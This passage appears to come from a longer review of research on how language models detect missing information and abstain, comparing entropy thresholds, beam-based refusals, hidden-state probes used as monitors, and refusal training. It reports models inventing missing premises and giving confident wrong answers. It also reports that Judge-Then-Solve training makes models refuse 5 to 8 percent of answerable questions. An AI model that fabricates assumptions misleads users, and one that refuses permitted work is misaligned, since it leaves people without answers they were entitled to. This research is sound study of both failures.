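Comparing beams cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share. Beams can share a mistake when a question lacks information and the model fills the gap with a familiar assumption. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometry example that asks how likely it is that three points all lie within one radius of each other. The question doesn't say how to choose the points, or whether to measure distance along the circle or in a straight line.

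A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, treated the question as a standard competition problem and calculated an answer. Its mean token entropy was 0.26 nats, and only 8 percent of its tokens had an entropy above 1 nat.

Gu and colleagues then measured the mean entropy over all generated tokens, working included, on two collections of underspecified questions. One contains mathematical problems with a missing premise. The other, part of a benchmark called AbstentionBench, covers history, mathematics, science and medical diagnosis. Judge-Then-Solve is their own training method:

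| Model | Missing premise | AbstentionBench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.283 | 0.404 | 0.359 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.334 | 0.421 | 0.389 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 0.453 | 0.844 | 0.625 |

These figures do not show whether an entropy threshold would work, because there are no matching figures for answerable questions. A mean entropy of 0.36 nats suggests missing information only if answerable questions usually have lower entropy.

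### Training that raised entropy and refusals

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several responses to each question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The plain version rewards right answers and justified refusals. Judge-Then-Solve also makes the model follow a fixed order:

1. Check what information the question supplies, and write "answerable" or "unanswerable".
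2. If the verdict is "unanswerable", stop reasoning and refuse.
3. Otherwise, solve the problem.

Gu and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 1,091 examples of this format. They then used reinforcement learning, with extra rewards for keeping to the format and acting on the verdict, and a small adjustment for length. The table gives percentages of underspecified questions for two models, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen. "Noted" means that the response mentions the missing information somewhere:

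| Method | DeepSeek, noted | DeepSeek, refused | Qwen, noted | Qwen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.3 | 18.6 | 52.9 | 21.1 |
| Prompt to check for missing information | 56.5 | 52.7 | 72.8 | 65.8 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 69.4 | 63.6 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

Before training, both models noted the missing information in about half of the cases but refused to answer in only about a fifth. After Judge-Then-Solve training, nearly every response that noted missing information ended in a refusal. Qwen still failed to note it in 27 percent of cases, no fewer than with a suitable prompt.

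Gu and colleagues conclude that their training preserves the model's uncertainty and uses it to trigger refusals. The results for plain reinforcement learning make this doubtful, because refusals roughly tripled while mean entropy rose by only 0.03 nats. The larger rise under Judge-Then-Solve may come partly from a change in the content of the responses, whose average length fell from over 2,600 tokens to about 350. For example, a response with 200 tokens about the missing conditions at 0.8 nats each and 1,000 tokens of routine calculation at 0.2 nats each would have a mean entropy of 0.30 nats. Removing the calculation would raise the mean to 0.80 nats without making any remaining token less certain.

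The training also made the models refuse 5 to 8 percent of the well-defined questions, all of which they had answered before. The reported share of correct answers fell from 91.8 to 86.8 percent for DeepSeek and from 97.5 to 93.4 percent for Qwen. These shares probably leave out refused questions, since one intermediate version of Qwen is listed at 89.0 percent correct but answered only 76.8 percent of the questions. If so, after training DeepSeek correctly answered about 80 percent of all well-defined questions and Qwen about 88 percent, a larger loss than the "mild" one the paper describes.

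The rewards are also unsuitable for a hospital. A refusal earns 1 point if the question is underspecified and loses 1 if it is answerable, while a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Suppose a model correctly answers every answerable question, and a question is underspecified with probability q. Refusing earns 2q − 1 on average and answering earns 1 − q, so refusing is better only if q is above 2/3. Under the reliability score with a penalty of 10, the same model should refuse if q is above 1/12.

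### Reasoning that mentions the gap

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) found that reasoning models often show signs of detecting a flaw in a question but then fail to refuse it. The study tested five models on unanswerable mathematical problems, such as one that uses an operation without defining it. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, did so in 17 percent of cases. In 28 percent it invented a missing detail and gave an answer, and in the other 55 percent it ran out of tokens while still reasoning. Only the invented answers could mislead a user. The strongest model, Qwen3-14B, refused 54 percent of the problems.

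Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at points such as the word "wait" and asked for an immediate answer, to see what the models would have said earlier. In more than half of the responses that never finished, the model could answer "I don't know" at such a point. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason. Their explanations are weak evidence that they had detected the flaw on their own, because the question told them there was one.

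Liu and colleagues found better evidence by training a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal vectors, on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. For most models, the classifier told the two apart with over 80 percent accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

They then used it as a monitor. When the classifier indicated a flaw, the system added an instruction to refuse if any information was missing. For comparison, another monitor interrupted the reasoning and added the instruction if the model replied "I don't know" with high token probabilities. Each cell gives the percentage of unanswerable problems refused, then the percentage of answerable problems solved:

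| Monitor | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 / 61.9 | 21.1 / 69.7 | 47.2 / 60.9 |
| Probability of "I don't know" | 37.0 / 61.3 | 31.2 / 69.4 | 64.3 / 61.3 |
| Internal vectors | 60.9 / 60.9 | 73.9 / 67.3 | 75.3 / 61.6 |

The internal vectors led to many more refusals and only slightly fewer solved problems. However, the training and test problems came from the same dataset.

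### Refusals in lower-ranked beams and hidden states

Both ideas, looking for a refusal the model almost gave and reading its internal vectors, go back at least to Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They gave three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. They searched all the final beams for a refusal and returned "unanswerable" if they found one, instead of always returning the top beam.

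With three beams, this method raised Flan-UL2's F1 score for recognising unanswerable questions from 50.1 to 65.4 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. About half of the questions are unanswerable, so a system that refuses everything would score 66.7. The beam method is still far more useful, because it loses few correct answers. The share of answerable questions answered exactly right falls from 79.4 to 77.4 percent in one of the paper's tables and stays at 87.1 percent in another. With seven beams, the loss reaches nearly 8 points for some models and datasets.

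The method works only if the model gives a refusal a fairly high probability. The T5 models in the first EHRSQL experiments were trained without any refusals, so their beams would contain only queries. The method might work for the competition winners' model, which had learned to output "null". Mentioning in the prompt that the question might be unanswerable was simpler and helped Flan-UL2 much more, raising its F1 on SQuAD from 46.3 to 92.3.

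Slobodkin and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the last internal vector for the first output token, using 800 questions per dataset. These are its F1 scores with the ordinary prompt, next to what refusing everything would score given the share of unanswerable questions:

| Dataset | Classifier, three models | Refusing everything |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.8 to 90.4 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 85.5 to 87.3 | 81.6 |
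| MuSiQue | 75.5 to 78.3 | 57.4 |

The classifier does well on SQuAD and MuSiQue, but its lead on Natural Questions is small. When the information it relied on was removed from Flan-UL2's vectors, the F1 of the model's own refusals on SQuAD fell from 50.1 to 31.2. This suggests that the refusals depend on some of this information. The classifiers did worse on datasets they had not been trained on.

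Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, found a more serious problem with unfamiliar questions. They retested the classifier of Liu and colleagues with a threshold chosen on ordinary school mathematics. They compared it with a rule that counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the written reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage of well-posed problems stopped by mistake, then the percentage of flawed problems caught:

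| Problems | DeepSeek-14B, classifier | DeepSeek-14B, phrases | Qwen3-14B, classifier | Qwen3-14B, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC (same source as the threshold data) | 3 / 64 | 9 / 72 | 6 / 88 | 4 / 88 |
| UMWP | 4 / 56 | 3 / 43 | 3 / 68 | 7 / 69 |
| MiP | 31 / 88 | 4 / 79 | 40 / 94 | 6 / 83 |
| MMLU | 31 / 98 | 3 / 76 | 41 / 95 | 6 / 86 |

On the last two sets, the classifier catches more flawed problems but also stops 31 to 41 percent of the good ones. Its scores seem to have risen for both kinds, so a new threshold might prevent some of these errors. A version restricted to a single direction in the internal vectors stops only 2 to 19 percent of the good problems on these sets and still catches at least 85 percent of the flawed ones. This supports Xie and colleagues' suspicion that the original classifier had also learned incidental features of its training problems.

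Entropy did not transfer reliably either. With thresholds set the same way and results averaged over models, a measure based on the entropy of possible answers caught 55 percent of the flawed MiP problems but also stopped 19 percent of the well-posed ones. On MMLU it made few false stops but caught only 15 percent of the flawed problems. The phrase rule caught 73 percent on MiP and 75 percent on MMLU, with about 3 percent false stops on each. But, as Xie and colleagues note, no rule that uses only the reasoning text can work if that text looks the same for flawed and well-posed problems. Such a rule also can't be applied to a T5 model that writes only SQL, because the model produces no reasoning.

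### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Missing information is not the only cause of confident errors. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for them on general-knowledge questions that the model had shown it could answer. An error had to meet three conditions:

1. The model answers the plain question correctly and consistently, in one greedy answer and five random samples.
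2. It answers wrongly when a harmless introduction comes first, such as a child asking for help with a school project.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above the threshold that best separates right from wrong answers.

The three measures of certainty were the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. Depending on the model and the measure, 10 to 40 percent of the wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold. For the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, about a fifth of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9.

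These errors are less common as a share of all questions. With the child's introduction, the base version of Mistral gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 right ones on TriviaQA. About 20 percent of the wrong answers, or 0.7 percent of all answers, were above the threshold. Even that would be most of the errors allowed by a minimum precision of 99 percent.

Some of the errors also recurred when Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with a different introduction, about two students preparing for an exam. Of the high-certainty errors that Llama 3.1 8B made on TriviaQA with at least one of the two introductions, 27 percent occurred with both, compared with about 4 percent for random selections of errors.

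Some of the published examples are not clearly errors. One model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area. That is the usual term in ecology, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". This answer also counted as "high certainty" with a probability of only 0.31. Another model named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played the role in the 2018 series, but the reference answer is June Lockhart, who played it in the original. Other examples are clear mistakes. One model named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book with a probability of 0.99, although it had correctly named Scholastic when asked without the introduction. The true frequency is therefore probably somewhat below the reported range, but not zero.

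### Which token's entropy to use

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, tested four entropy thresholds as baselines for a new decoding method. Each question came with a passage that either contained the answer or did not, and they checked beforehand whether the model could answer from memory. A quarter of the inputs had neither source, so the model ought to refuse them, although a correct answer exists. The team chose each threshold on training data. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, their scores imply these approximate counts per 100 inputs:

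| Entropy used | Right answers | Wrong answers to answerable inputs | Answers to unanswerable inputs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| First token | 45 | 10 | 7 | 38 |
| Mean | 23 | 4 | 3 | 70 |
| Maximum | 16 | 2 | 1 | 81 |
| Minimum | 46 | 19 | 20 | 14 |

First-token entropy gives the best balance, blocking 18 of the 25 answers to unanswerable inputs and only 5 correct answers. Maximum entropy blocks nearly all 25 but also two thirds of the correct answers, so its threshold was much too strict for the test data. The differences in the table therefore reflect the thresholds as much as the signals. With Mistral 7B on the same dataset, maximum entropy did slightly better than first-token entropy.

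The new method runs the model with and without the passage and shifts towards a refusal when both predictions are uncertain. It still answered about 8 of the 25 unanswerable inputs, one more than the first-token threshold did, so its advantage here came from raising the number of right answers to 60.

### When right and wrong outputs have the same score

A rule that uses only a score treats outputs with the same score alike. If the query for the length of a hospital stay and the venous catheter query both have a maximum entropy of 0.02 nats, every threshold accepts both or refuses both. Calibration can't separate them, because it turns equal scores into equal probabilities.

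This puts a ceiling on precision. Let R be the number of right outputs and W the number of wrong ones. Suppose that a share β of the wrong outputs has the same distribution of scores as the right ones. A threshold that refuses a share a of the right outputs then refuses the same share of these wrong ones. Even if it also refuses every other wrong output, precision is at most

$$\frac{R(1-a)}{R(1-a) + \beta W(1-a)} = \frac{R}{R + \beta W}$$

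When some wrong answers have the same distribution of scores as right answers, a stricter threshold removes the same share of both, so the model answers fewer questions without raising its maximum precision. In the first EHRSQL test, the model without a threshold gave about 639 right and 361 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. If a fifth of the wrong answers had scores like those of right answers, precision could not exceed 90 percent. To reach 99 percent, fewer than 1.8 percent of the wrong answers could have such scores. Real distributions seldom match exactly, so a very strict threshold may still raise precision a little.

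### Can training or another signal restore the difference?

Outputs with equal scores can, in principle, still differ inside the model. The model computes its token probabilities from an internal vector, and many different vectors give the same entropy, so the vectors contain at least as much information as the score. Liu and colleagues show that some of this information concerns missing premises. But using it requires labelled examples of flawed questions, and tests by Xie and colleagues show that a classifier can fail badly when the questions change.

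Training can also teach the model to refuse outright, as Gu and colleagues showed, but the model then loses some right answers. The refusal is part of the model's output, so it needs no entropy threshold. The trained model may still make confident errors on the questions it answers, and Gu and colleagues did not test whether entropy detects them.

Current models differ widely in how often they guess, according to tests that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, published in October and November 2026. The firm measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The differences suggest that frequent guessing is avoidable, but they do not show what causes it or how confident the guesses were. The test questions have correct answers, so the rates may differ for questions that have none.

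The hospital case is also harder than the mathematical one because nothing in the wording of the appointment question shows that the database cannot answer it, whereas a careful reader can see that a math problem leaves an operation undefined. Even adding the table and column names to T5's input made little difference, so the model's internal vectors might contain little information that a classifier could use to detect such questions.
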